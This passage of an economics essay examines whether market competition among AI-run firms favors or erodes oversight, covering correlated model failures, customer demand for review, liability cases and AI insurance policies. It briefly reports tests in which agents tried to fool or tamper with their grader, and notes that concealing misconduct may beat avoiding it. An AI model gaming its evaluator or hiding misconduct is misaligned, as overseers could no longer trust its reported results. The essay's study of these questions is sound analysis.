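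| Family of AI systems | Growth over five years if people restore only aligned systems | Growth over five years if people restore every system |
|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| Half aligned, half self-directed | 5.2 times | 9.4 times |
| All aligned | 5.1 times | 5.1 times |

When people restore only aligned systems, the mixed family grows fastest, because its aligned members insure it against failures while its other members grow quickly in normal years. Lo and Zhao likewise find that selection can favor a mixture. When people restore every system, the selfish family easily outgrows the others.

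The advantage of alignment disappears if people often misjudge which systems are aligned, or if AI systems can restore themselves. People may also stop trying to tell systems apart, since everyone benefits when someone else does it. Lo and Zhao show that even where some alignment survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

Harsh penalties can backfire if people judge systems by appearances, because concealing misconduct may become easier than avoiding it. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's 2026 hacking tests, in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

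If a failure hit many AI-run firms at once, customers, lenders and insurers would decide which ones to rescue. They could favor firms that had kept their oversight, but only if they had reliable evidence of which firms had done so.

### How AI-run firms differ from human ones

Selection should work faster on AI-run firms. A low-cost manufacturer may need years to find land and train workers before it can expand, while an AI-run firm can expand by running more copies of its software as long as computing power is available. This makes it easier to meet Becker's condition that low-cost firms can expand without their unit costs rising. But a firm can copy a better way of checking the software's work just as quickly, so faster selection favors whichever practice lowers costs.

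Shleifer's income effect should matter less, because a model trained to refuse fraud doesn't become poorer when the firm has a bad year. If the model places a fixed value on avoiding harm, it resembles the supplier in the irrelevance result, at least until the firm can no longer break even. But the firm may replace the model with one that refuses less, and competition would then influence what developers train models to refuse.

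AI-run firms also share errors, as human firms rarely do. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year, and customers, insurers and managers can learn from them. If all the firms use the same model and can fail only together, they have a 1 percent chance of all failing in any year and about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a failure. Firms that skipped checks could take most of the market during a decade without failures, and their low prices would look like good management.

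### Buyers and cheaper checks

Customers may regard review as part of what they are buying, a benefit missing from the argument that competition selects for less oversight. In the bookkeeping example, suppose customers bear half the harm and the firm bears none. Review is then worth 22.5 cents per task to customers and costs the firm 10 cents. If customers can see which firms review their work, careful firms can charge more and still win business, so competition favors oversight.

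However, customers will not pay to prevent harm to strangers, and they may be unable to see how carefully a firm checks its work. Catalini and colleagues warn that buyers who can't tell careful work from careless work will drive careful firms out. They suggest keeping secure records of which model and tools produced a result and who approved it. Such records would lower the cost of checking, and buyers might pay more for work that comes with them.

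AI could also make oversight much cheaper. If it reduced the cost of a review from $2 to 50 cents, with the same effect on errors, review would pay for itself at a liability share of about 6 percent instead of 22 percent. Some work is also easier to check than to do. For example, a computer can verify a mathematical proof without any record of how it was found.

Cheap automatic checks could nevertheless weaken the case for human ones. Suppose software checks every bookkeeping task for 1 cent and removes 60 percent of the harm, leaving 20 cents of harm per task. Almost any firm would buy it. Adding human review for 10 cents could then reduce the harm to 5 cents, preventing only 15 cents more. The liability share needed to justify human review would rise to 67 percent. Most firms would be safer than they were without any checks, but a human would be less likely to see the errors that software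 misses.

### Insurance and liability for AI agents

Evidence on how firms oversee their agents is mixed and comes mainly from large technology companies. Meta planned to automate most of its product risk reviews, while OpenAI devoted substantial computing power to monitoring its models. Neither company faced competition from a profitable AI-run firm.

Courts can hold firms responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger's loss was easy to trace to one company. Harm that is small, delayed or spread among many people is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a firm may pay for only a small share of the harm it causes, even where the law is clear.

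Insurers could encourage oversight by charging careful firms less. If the bookkeeping firm's liability share is 50 percent, review saves its insurer 22.5 cents per task, more than enough to fund a discount that covers the 10-cent cost of review. But if the insurer charges every firm the same premium, a fully insured firm saves nothing by reviewing, so it has no more incentive to review than if its liability share were zero.

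So far, many insurers seem to prefer avoiding the risk to pricing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses for American business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses.

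Many insurance policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this could lead to disputed claims. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh says that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

An insurance exclusion for AI can strengthen oversight at a firm with substantial assets, because the firm must then pay for its own errors. It has much less effect on a firm with $1,000, which can close after a large claim and leave the victim unpaid. Other firms may not change their behavior because they don't know they have lost coverage. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. Her company aims to supply insurers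 with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in the problem, but the exclusions Jergler describes make her concern reasonable.

Insurance designed for AI agents is beginning to appear. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will sell American businesses a policy that covers cases in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval or operates outside established controls, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It can pay for investigating an incident, correcting bad output and recovering from unauthorized payments, and it can cover claims by people who suffer injury or discrimination. The policy could make victims more likely to be compensated. But because it covers failures of oversight, it could also make firms less careful unless Cowbell charges firms with weak controls more or refuses to cover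 them.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Because Harbor would pay for the errors it missed, it would have a stronger incentive to catch them than the auditors in Gujarat, who lost nothing when they approved a polluting factory.

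A fault in one popular model could bring any such insurer claims from most of its customers at once. Harbor had just raised $10 million. If it had no other money for claims, 2,000 errors of $5,000 each would use that up.
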